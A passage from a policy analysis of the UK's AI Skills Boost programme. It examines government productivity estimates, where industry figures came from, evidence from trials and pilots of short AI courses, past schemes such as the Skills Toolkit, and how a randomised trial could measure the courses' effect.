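AI use was already growing fast when the programme began. The ONS found that the share of businesses with 10 or more employees using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. Starmer's announcement came about 20 months into that period, and the free foundation courses opened only five months before it ended.

The programme was also too small to have caused much of the rise in use among workers. Even if each of the 1.7 million completions reported by April 2026 came from a different person, those people would make up about 5% of the UK's 33.4 million workers, and many more people than that had started using AI.

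Other likely causes include improvements in AI tools and software companies' decisions to build them into products that offices already use. The same growth has happened in countries without AI Skills Boost. The ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with about 36% in the UK.

Adoption can also lead to training. An employer that buys an AI assistant will often train its staff to use it, as HMRC did. Course completions and AI use would then rise together even if the courses led nobody to start using AI. To measure the programme's effect, a survey would at least have to compare people who had taken a course with similar people who had not.

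### The £7.5 billion estimate

DSIT's forecast for the programme is a single multiplication. In the explainer, the department took average GVA per worker, about £77,000, and assumed that training would raise it by 1%:

£77,000 × 1% = £770 per worker

£770 × 10 million workers = £7.7 billion a year

DSIT rounded this to "over £7.5 billion". It would be about 0.3% of the UK's GVA in 2024.

DSIT acknowledged that the 1% gain was an assumption ("if we cautiously assume"), called the result "highly uncertain" and promised to monitor the programme to measure the returns more accurately. The result is proportional to the assumed gain, so 0.1% would be worth £770 million a year and 2% would be worth £15.4 billion.

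A 1% gain could be realistic. For someone who works 1,600 hours a year, that is 16 hours, or about 20 minutes a working week. A person who learned to draft routine emails with AI might save that much. But the employer would gain only if the person used the time productively, and many learners will rarely use AI after the course.

DSIT also assumed that the programme would reach its full target and that every learner would be a worker with average output. Under the same 1% assumption, the 1.7 million completions would be worth at most £1.3 billion a year.

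DSIT also did not adjust its estimate for training that would have happened anyway. If that were half of the total, the gain due to AI Skills Boost would fall to under £4 billion. Nor did DSIT subtract costs, such as the working time people spend on courses. Its calculation shows what a given gain would be worth, but is not evidence that the courses produce one.

### The wage premium behind the 1%

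To support the idea that AI skills make workers more productive, DSIT cited International Monetary Fund (IMF) research that found a UK wage premium of about 7.5–8% for AI skills. A 1% gain looks very modest by comparison, but the premium is a correlation in job adverts, and the IMF did not study anyone who had taken a course.

*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed online job adverts from 2020 to 2024 that listed both pay and required skills. It compared adverts from the same year, county, industry and detailed occupation, and allowed for the number of skills each advert listed. UK adverts that required a new AI skill offered about 7.5–8% more pay than similar adverts that did not. This was true both for skills in using AI tools and for skills in building AI systems.

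Comparing such similar jobs rules out many other explanations for higher pay, such as a job being in London. But employers that ask for AI skills may also be more profitable, or may want more experienced people. In either case they would offer higher pay even if AI skills added nothing to a worker's output.

The premium is also for skills that employers considered important enough to name in an advert, which may be well beyond what a person can learn in 20 minutes. It could shrink, because employers pay more for scarce skills and training 10 million people would make basic AI skills common.

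DSIT left out the same research's finding that in the United States, the premium for using AI tools was only about 2%, and the high premiums were for people who build AI systems. The American figure is relevant because the foundation courses teach people to use AI. DSIT's 1% is about an eighth of the UK premium but about half of the American one, so it looks much less cautious when compared with the American figure.

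The IMF study by Jaumotte and colleagues also found that greater demand for AI skills brought no overall gain in jobs in American local labour markets. In occupations where AI can do much of the work and is less likely to assist workers, employment after five years was 3.6% lower in regions with more demand for AI skills. These results are about employers' demand for skills, so they do not mean that training workers reduces employment, but they show that higher advertised pay for some workers is a poor measure of the benefit to everyone.

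### How DSIT reached £55 billion to £140 billion

DSIT used a separate model to estimate what AI could add to the whole economy in 2030. The model started from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, research for the OECD by Filippucci and colleagues (2025). They combined measured gains on individual tasks with estimates of how much of each country's work AI could affect and how quickly firms would adopt it. They estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

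DSIT converted this into pounds in five steps. Its published example is the medium case, in which adoption rises from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034 and AI adds 0.97 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

1. DSIT estimated adoption in 2030, six years into the ten-year period, by assuming that it grows by the same proportion every year: 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(6/10) ≈ 19.2%.
2. It divided this by adoption in 2034 to find how far the economy would have got: 19.2 ÷ 47 ≈ 40.8%.
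3. It added up ten years of extra growth to find the full productivity gain by 2034: 1.0097^10 − 1 ≈ 10.1%.
4. It multiplied the full gain by the progress made by 2030: 10.1% × 40.8% ≈ 4.1%.
5. It applied that percentage to the £2,840 billion of GVA it expected in 2030, which gives about £117 billion.

DSIT published the inputs for the slow and rapid cases but not the full calculations. Applying the same steps to those inputs gives the two ends of its range.

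| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Extra productivity growth a year, in percentage points | 0.39 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Adoption in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| 2030 adoption as a share of the 2034 level | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Full productivity gain by 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Productivity gain in 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Extra GVA in 2030 | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |

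The £140 billion in the January press release is the rapid case, rounded down. DSIT carefully wrote that greater adoption of AI was "potentially unlocking up to" that amount. But it put the figure in an announcement about free courses, without giving the bottom of the range or mentioning its £7.5 billion estimate for the courses. A reader could easily take £140 billion as the return on the training, though it is almost 19 times DSIT's estimate for the courses. The UK government's later *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* gave the whole range and attributed it to AI adoption.

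None of the model's five steps includes training, so the model cannot show how much of the gain would come from AI Skills Boost, or whether adoption would be slower without it. Adding the two estimates would double-count any extra output from trained workers using AI, because that output would already be part of the gain from adoption.

Adoption in 2030 is only one and a half times as high in the rapid case as in the slow case, but the extra GVA is more than two and a half times as large. DSIT explained that the range also depends on whether companies develop software that makes AI more useful, which a course for office workers would do little to encourage.

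### How well the model fits newer data

By the ONS's measure, 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees were using AI in June 2026, already above even the 22.2% adoption in the model's rapid case for 2030. If the two measures were equivalent, the economic gains should also be arriving early.

The ONS's measure of AI adoption is probably not equivalent to the model's, because the ONS counts a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot in the same way as one that has reorganised its work around AI. Of businesses with 10 or more employees, 35% used AI, and 10% of those used it extensively. That is about 3.5% of all businesses of that size, below the model's starting point of 5%. DSIT's telephone survey also suggests that adoption can come well before financial gains. Among firms using AI in spring 2025, 75% said it had improved their workforce's productivity, but 77% had seen no change in revenue.

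DSIT's method for spreading the gains over the decade also has a large effect. The model counts the 5% adoption that already existed in 2024 as progress towards the future gain, so its medium case includes about £28 billion of gains in 2024, before any of the ten years of extra growth. Counting only adoption after 2024 would lower the medium estimate for 2030 from £117 billion to about £97 billion, and the range to roughly £44 billion to £120 billion.

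On the other hand, if productivity grew by an extra 0.97% every year from the start, the medium estimate would be about £169 billion. DSIT's assumption that most of the gain comes late in the decade is therefore fairly cautious. The model shows how large the effect of AI could be under stated assumptions, but a figure such as £117 billion could easily be tens of billions too high or too low.

### Where the £400 billion came from

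The largest figure in the January press release came from two companies, and neither gave a source for it. Maureen Costello of Google Cloud said that training people in AI was "key to unlocking" a productivity boost worth over £400 billion by 2030. Sue Duke of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, also said that AI could add more than £400 billion to the economy.

The figure comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report that the consultancy Public First produced for Google. According to the report, AI tools "could create over £400bn in value" for the UK economy by 2030. Google added the qualifier "under the right conditions" in its announcement, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023).

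The government then adopted the number in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025. The plan said that AI adoption could grow the economy by "an additional £400 billion by 2030", and named the Google report only in a footnote. In October 2025, Skills England credited the figure to the Action Plan and put a "£400bn AI skills gap" in its headline, although the figure was an estimate of everything AI might add to the economy, not of a skills shortage. Three months later, Google's Costello used the number, which came from research Google had commissioned, in a government press release.

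The £400 billion figure is nearly three times the top of DSIT's range. Google's *UK AI Opportunity Agenda* equates it to 2.6% annualised GDP growth, twice the highest gain in the OECD research. The figure appears to be extra annual output by 2030, because six years of 2.6% growth would add about £430 billion to the UK's 2024 GVA.

Public First also estimated that AI tools could save the average worker over 100 hours a year. Saving 100 hours for each of 33.4 million workers would be worth roughly £160 billion, at the average output of about £48 an hour. The rest of the £400 billion would have to come from other sources, such as new products and businesses. The £400 billion estimate also left out AI's effect on some jobs and businesses, according to HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*, so it is closer to an estimate of the possible benefits than a forecast of the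 net result. Neither it nor DSIT's £140 billion estimate can be used to work out what a training programme would contribute.

The CBI's *AI Skills Report* cites government analysis that full adoption of AI could raise productivity by about 1.5% a year, worth £47 billion annually. Since 1.5% of the UK's GVA is about £40 billion, that sum is probably the gain added in each year. It would therefore build up over time and is not directly comparable with DSIT's total for 2030. In September 2026, the Learning and Work Institute and the Rigby Foundation published an estimate of £80 billion (Woollacott, 2026, *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*). They argued that the UK would realise AI's full potential only if it invested more in training, and called for a tax credit for employers that provide it. Their focus on training is closer to the programme's purpose, but they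 were arguing for much more investment than a set of free short courses.

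## What trials and evaluations say about short AI courses

Almost no published trials compare workers who took a short AI course with similar workers who took none. The trials of 2025 and 2026 mostly compared one kind of training with another, or relied on people's ratings of their own skills. The most encouraging British results come from pilots that Google commissioned. These pilots suggest that several hours of tailored training can make using AI a habit, but they had no comparison group, and the training was much longer than a 20-minute online module.

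### Trials of brief AI training

Trials of AI tools provide good evidence that AI can help people work faster. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that researchers in these trials typically encourage one randomly chosen group to use generative AI and give the other group no access to it. The difference between the groups measures the effect of access to AI, not what a course adds for someone who already has a chatbot, as most people who take the foundation courses do.

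*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) came closer, reporting a one-day experiment on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, a founding partner of AI Skills Boost, and everyone in the experiment used Microsoft's Copilot. One group learned Copilot's features and basic prompting. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it context and improving its answers over several exchanges. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at Gap, which an AI model marked out of 20.

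The "thought partner" group's best documents were better than the other group's. However, it trained in the afternoon and the other group in the morning, so the time of day could explain some of the difference. The analysis covered only 210 documents from the 388 participants, and the researchers warned that participants had dropped out of the two groups at different rates and that a document's length affected its mark. They did not follow up with participants after that day. Both groups received training, so the experiment compared two kinds of lesson but did not test whether either was better than none.

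The researchers also asked some pairs to discuss a plan on a video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. These pairs produced far fewer documents, and of lower quality, than pairs who worked as they liked. Of the 165 people in this group whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet online and only 37 used Copilot together as planned.

A second randomised study tested an exercise closer in form to an online module. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) recruited 313 American adults through a crowdsourcing site and had some of them play the part of a language model being trained. Those who did rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. These self-ratings don't show whether the participants would do a job better.

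*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) found that trainees in a robotics programme did significantly better on the quizzes at the end of each unit but did not significantly improve on two separate tests of AI literacy. There were few trainees (13 in the first group), so the researchers could easily have missed a modest gain. Even so, when a company reports good quiz results for its own course, those results show only that learners remember the course.

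Few studies look at what people do after a course. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 87 university educators who took an online AI course and built chatbots as their main assignment. It analysed 214 chatbots and more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half, and found that the way educators tested their chatbots did not match how people later used them. This is better evidence of practice than a survey, but building a chatbot is a much larger task than anything in a beginners' module, and the study followed only educators who had taken the course.

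The best argument for short courses is indirect. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. People gained more from AI if they were better at getting useful answers from it, filtering them and checking them. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict the gains. Anand and Idan recommended short training in these skills, which resemble several in Skills England's benchmark. However, people who are already good at using AI may differ in other ways from people who learn the same techniques in a lesson, so a course might not produce the same gains.

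Surveys that compare trained and untrained workers report much larger differences. The London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti surveyed nearly 3,000 workers worldwide, according to Protiviti's *AI Boosts Productivity by the Equivalent of One Workday Per Week* (2025). Trained employees said AI saved them 11 hours a week, compared with 5 for untrained employees, HRTech Edge reported. The six-hour gap is probably much larger than the effect of training, because employers tend to train the staff whose jobs suit AI and enthusiasts are more likely to sign up.

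### Google's AI Works pilots

Google published the results of its AI Works pilots on 25 April 2025, about six weeks before Starmer announced the partnership. According to CNN (2025), the main message was that permission to use AI and a few hours of training could help double its adoption. Public First ran the evaluation. Google's partners in the pilots were the trade union Community, the small business network Enterprise Nation and two groups of schools.

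Public First's *AI Works* (2025) gives the share of participants who used AI every day before the training and about three months later.

| Group | Training | Daily use before | Daily use at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| School staff | A 2.5-hour workshop, then up to six optional 45-minute online sessions | 19% | 47% |
| Union members | Three one-hour sessions | 9% | About three times as high |
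| Small and medium-sized businesses | Five one-hour webinars and four 30-minute sessions, or one full day | 29% | 60% |

Across all three groups, the share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 37% to 71%. Weekly use among women over 55 rose from 17% to 56%, although the sample included few of them. This matters for AI Skills Boost because older women were among the least likely to use AI beforehand.

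Public First described the training as lasting between 2.5 and 5 hours, but the full set of business webinars adds up to seven hours. Even the shortest version was more than seven times as long as a 20-minute course. Trainers also tailored the sessions to each group's work, and the school staff and union members could get one-to-one help. Public First found no significant difference in AI use or attitudes between people who trained in person and those who trained online, which favours the government's approach. However, both groups attended live sessions, and the comparison did not include web pages that people click through alone.

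Without a comparison group, the best available check is Public First's own polling of UK workers. The share using generative AI at work rose by six percentage points, from 28% in August 2024 to 34% in early March 2025. Frequent use among the participants rose by 34 points over a shorter period. The two measures differ, but the gap is wide enough that the training probably had some effect. People who agree to attend AI training may have been about to try the tools anyway, which could explain part of the rise.

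The same check would be much less reassuring today. *Unlocking Britain's next era of productivity* (Alessi, 2026), a post by the head of Google in the UK and Ireland, put workplace AI use at 73%, up from 34% a year earlier. At that rate, use grows by about ten percentage points every three months, even without any particular course. A company that surveyed its learners before and after training in 2026 could credit its training with that whole increase.

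The follow-up period may also have been shorter than three months. According to most of the dates on Public First's charts, the surveys just after training took place between 7 November 2024 and 15 January 2025, and the later surveys between 20 December and 19 February. School staff answered the later survey right after the Christmas holidays, at most about two months after the earliest post-training surveys. Public First may have counted the three months from the first workshop, before the optional sessions had finished.

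Participants estimated that AI was saving them 122 hours a year, about 7.6% of a 1,600-hour working year and nearly eight times the gain that DSIT assumed for AI Skills Boost. But they were asked how much time they saved by using AI, so those who already used it before the training would have included their existing savings. People are also poor at estimating how long a task would have taken without a tool. Public First's claim that training returns ten times its cost is a modelled figure, and the pilots could not show how much of the benefit came from the training. Public First acknowledged the main limitation, that this was not a formal academic study.

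Google had an interest in the result. Trainees described using Gemini, its AI assistant, in their email and spreadsheets, and Google's *AI’s potential to tackle the UK’s productivity puzzle* says the company was adapting its own training programme in line with the findings. The report's advice was still more demanding than what the government adopted. Public First recommended that Skills England support accreditation for short modules, and the foundation badge introduced nine months later is close to that idea. It also recommended that public sector workers get interactive training for their specific roles, with follow-up support and clear workplace policies, none of which a general online course provides by itself.

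### What Skills England's study found about practice at work

Ameen (2026), Skills England's research partner, reached a similar conclusion in *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK*, writing that AI skills "should not be approached as a one-off course". The study drew on 23 workshops with around 150 organisations, a survey with 536 responses from employers, and ten case studies. It appeared in June 2026, less than five months after the government opened its one-off courses to every adult. Skills England updated the case studies in July.

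Ameen found that effective training is practical, easy to access, built into people's work, modular, able to expand across an organisation, and kept up to date. The foundation courses do well on two of these because they are short and anyone with an internet connection can take them. They are weakest on practice at work, since a course for 10 million people cannot use each learner's own documents and decisions. Ameen also found that employers' main problem was capacity, including limited time, pressure on staff and cost. Employers still have to find time for staff to take a free course.

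The case study with the clearest numbers is of Roche, a pharmaceutical company that made AI training compulsory for more than 100,000 employees in the second half of 2025. According to Skills England's *Supporting case studies* (2026), sessions typically lasted 30 to 45 minutes, about as long as the shorter foundation courses. Roche combined them with approved AI tools, local "champions" and, in one department, fortnightly meetings where around 150 people shared examples from their work. Half the staff in that department reported saving at least four hours a week, a quarter reported saving about one hour, and the rest reported saving less.

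Those savings are impressive, but they come from one department, and employees got the training, the tools and the meetings together. The case is good evidence that short sessions can be part of a successful effort, though not that they would have achieved much without the tools and meetings.

Other employers also provided support alongside the lessons. Airbus required training before staff could use generative AI, and built AI skills into its yearly workforce planning. KPMG put a learning assistant inside the software its staff used every day, and senior leaders sponsored a yearly series of AI events. The closest case to AI Skills Boost is a set of short modules in plain English from the Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity, for people with little online experience. Community organisations help learners through them. The charity's early evidence was that learners and staff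 felt more confident and that some learners had begun to use AI on their own.

Skills England cautioned that the organisations' self-reported results were unaudited and that the cases were illustrative rather than representative. Companies whose training had failed would also have had less reason to volunteer. The emphasis on practice and employer support is still persuasive because it appears in organisations as different as an aircraft manufacturer and a small marketing agency, and it fits the AI Works results.

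### One Big Thing

The civil service has measured the results of a short online course for a large workforce, though the course covered data rather than AI. In the 2023 round of One Big Thing, officials took a 90-minute online course and could spend up to seven hours learning in total. The UK government found that the average number of correct answers in a data skills test rose from 6.3 to 6.9 in one business unit. Across the civil service, participants' ratings of their awareness and confidence rose by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

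Only 23% of those who registered recorded the full seven hours. The evaluators found no meaningful change in how many people took further data courses on the civil service's learning platform. They had no comparison group, and people chose whether to take the tests, so even these small gains may not be due to the training.

The evaluators argued that very small improvements can be valuable across a whole organisation, which is also the best argument for AI Skills Boost. The argument is fair when the course is cheap, but it depends on the improvement being real and lasting. The evaluators also recommended giving people more help to apply the lessons to their own jobs, such as realistic scenarios, templates and prompts from managers.

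The government does not appear to have published an evaluation of the 2025 round on AI, which contributed to the programme's first million completions. The Civil Service reported at the launch that 28% of officials felt confident using AI at work. In *People Survey 2025*, Dunton (2026) reported that about a quarter of respondents to an autumn 2025 survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The survey had not asked about this before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Repeating both questions would show whether confidence and time savings had grown, but not whether the course or the rollout of Copilot was responsible.

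### The Skills Toolkit

The closest precedent for the AI Skills Hub was the Skills Toolkit, a government web page that linked to free courses from many of the same companies. The Department for Education launched it on the National Careers Service website on 28 April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, to help people improve their digital and number skills. The material came from organisations such as Amazon, Microsoft, LinkedIn and the Open University. The government spent more than £1 million developing and promoting the toolkit.

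Course providers initially reported 136,000 registrations in about the first month. After some of them found faults in their data, the Department for Education cut the total to 97,615, even though the new figure covered a longer period, to the end of September 2020. By 28 November 2021 there had been about 241,700 registrations and 48,600 completions (Department for Education, 2021). The last published totals, for May 2022, were 256,200 registrations and 51,700 completions, or about one completion for every five registrations.

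Even the completion figures were doubtful. In March 2021 the department admitted that a completion might only mean that someone had opened the learning material (Camden, *DfE admits official Skills Toolkit completion data may just be starts*). Some providers counted a course as complete once a user had looked at it for three minutes. The department also did not know which country learners were in. But according to FE Week, almost half of the 79 courses required no registration, so the figures would have missed some people who learned something.

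In a letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation, *Use of unpublished data during Parliamentary Questions*, Gregory (2021) objected that the government had twice given Parliament Toolkit figures it had not yet published. She asked for enough detail about the methods for readers to understand the figures.

The government seems never to have published an evaluation of whether the Toolkit worked. When an MP asked what assessment it had made of the site's effectiveness, the skills minister, Gillian Keegan (2021), replied in *Skills Toolkit* that employers wanted digital and number skills, which doesn't show that people learned from the courses. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had already described the courses as having a "transformational impact" on people on furlough.

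The department stopped publishing the data after May 2022. Camden's *Skills toolkit platform launched in lockdown is under review* reports that the department said it was reviewing the site and did not have reliable figures because some providers had not sent complete returns. FE Week later reported that the Toolkit had closed after about two years. The department does not appear to have given a public reason for the closure. Poor data is the most likely contributor, but falling demand may also have mattered. Registrations averaged about 10,000 a month between September 2020 and November 2021, then fell to roughly 2,400 a month, although missing returns and withdrawn courses account for some of that drop.

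AI Skills Boost has corrected some of these faults and kept others.

| | Skills Toolkit | AI Skills Boost |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a completion | Varied by provider, sometimes just opening the material | No published common definition |
| Published figures | Registrations and completions, usually monthly, with some figures by course | Occasional totals, with no figures by company or course |
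| Quality checks | No external quality assurance | Skills England assessed the foundation courses, but the wider catalogue had obvious errors |
| Signing up | Not needed for almost half the courses | Learners need an account on the Hub |
| Following up learners | No published results | PwC's contract required a survey after 6 to 12 months |

The assessment of the foundation courses is a real improvement, and so is the requirement to contact learners later. But the new programme is less open than the Toolkit. The Department for Education published long notes on the Toolkit's weaknesses beside the figures, which allowed journalists and the regulator to challenge the figures. DSIT has given outsiders much less to check. Cisco, Google and Amazon's cloud business were among four providers that could not supply complete Toolkit data in late 2021, and all three are now partners in AI Skills Boost.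 Their record-keeping may have improved, but it would be unwise to assume so without published methods.

### The evaluation that ministers promised

In April 2026 Baroness Lloyd promised to judge the Hub's value for money by usage, learner surveys and productivity gains. In her answer, published by Parallel Parliament, she gave no date for results and did not mention a comparison group.

Lloyd's answer was about the Hub, but most of the programme's courses take place on the companies' own platforms. A week later, Narayan told the Commons that the government evaluates all the AI training it funds. That would not include the AI Skills Boost courses, which the companies pay for. He said only that the government "continues to track delivery" of those courses, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. Tracking delivery means counting courses, so most of the programme's courses may fall outside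 any evaluation of what people learned.

No results from Lloyd's framework appear to be public yet. This may be partly because almost everyone on the Hub registered after 28 January 2026, so the first large group of six-month surveys was not due until late July, the month Burnham abolished DSIT. The twelve-month surveys begin in January 2027, after the planned change of supplier. Unless the government requires the new supplier to continue them, it may not learn what happened to the people who joined in the busiest weeks.

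The government has made more progress evaluating a smaller scheme. On the day it expanded AI Skills Boost, it published *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), about subsidised AI training for small firms in professional and business services. The report describes how the scheme ran and the firms' starting position, which a later phase can use to look for changes.

### How a trial could measure the effect

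The courses are open to everyone, so the government cannot stop a comparison group from taking them, but it can randomly choose who is invited first. For example, it could recruit several hundred employers, ask a random half to give staff paid time for a course in the spring, and invite the rest six months later. Just before the second group's turn, researchers would compare all the staff at both sets of employers, including those who ignored the invitation. Because chance decided the order, improvements in AI tools and growing public interest would affect both groups equally.

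Randomising employers is better than randomising individuals, because colleagues share tips. Both groups should also have the same AI tools throughout. If an employer introduced Copilot and a course together, as HMRC did, a trial could not separate their effects.

The numbers needed are manageable. Suppose 35% of staff would use AI every week without the course, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs:

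7.84 × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470 people

The 7.84 comes from those two levels of certainty. People at the same employer tend to behave alike, so each extra colleague adds less information. With 20 people from each employer and a typical correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the requirement roughly doubles to 2,900 people in each group, or about 145 employers.

Low take-up would be the biggest threat. If only one in five invited people took the course, a five-point effect on them would be a one-point difference between the groups, and the trial would need about 25 times as many people. This is why paid study time matters to the design. Researchers could still estimate the effect on those who took the course because of the invitation, by dividing the difference in AI use by the difference in take-up:

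1 percentage point ÷ 20% = 5 percentage points

This works only if the invitation changes AI use solely by getting people to take the course. An email from the chief executive praising AI might encourage people to use AI even if they never open the course.

The trial should measure more than confidence. Staff could complete a realistic task, such as finding the errors in an AI-written letter, and markers could score it without knowing which group each person was in. Records of how often people use AI would be more reliable than asking them to remember. Pay would be a poor main measure, because a 20-minute course is unlikely to change it within six months and it varies for many other reasons. A third group of employers could receive the course plus regular practice sessions with a manager, to test Ameen's main conclusion directly.

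Trials like this are under way elsewhere. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* is the registered plan for a study of more than 700 relationship managers in about 300 branches of a bank in Mexico and Spain. All have AI tools, but only those in randomly chosen branches receive a short, intensive course built around their daily work. The study is due to end in June 2027. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a registered trial of training and reminders for employees who have AI at work but do not use it, a group that a voluntary online course easily misses.

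The UK government has run such trials too. According to the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy final evaluation report*, officials used a randomised waiting list in 2025 to test a course that prepares civil servants to teach evaluation methods. The British trial closest in subject, reported in the Cabinet Office's *Summary Report DEP RCT*, covered three online modules aimed mainly at senior civil servants, including one called AI Confidence. NHS England's planned extension of Copilot could allow an even larger trial. If hospitals received the software at the same time but offered the foundation course in random order, the government could find out within a year whether the course made any difference.
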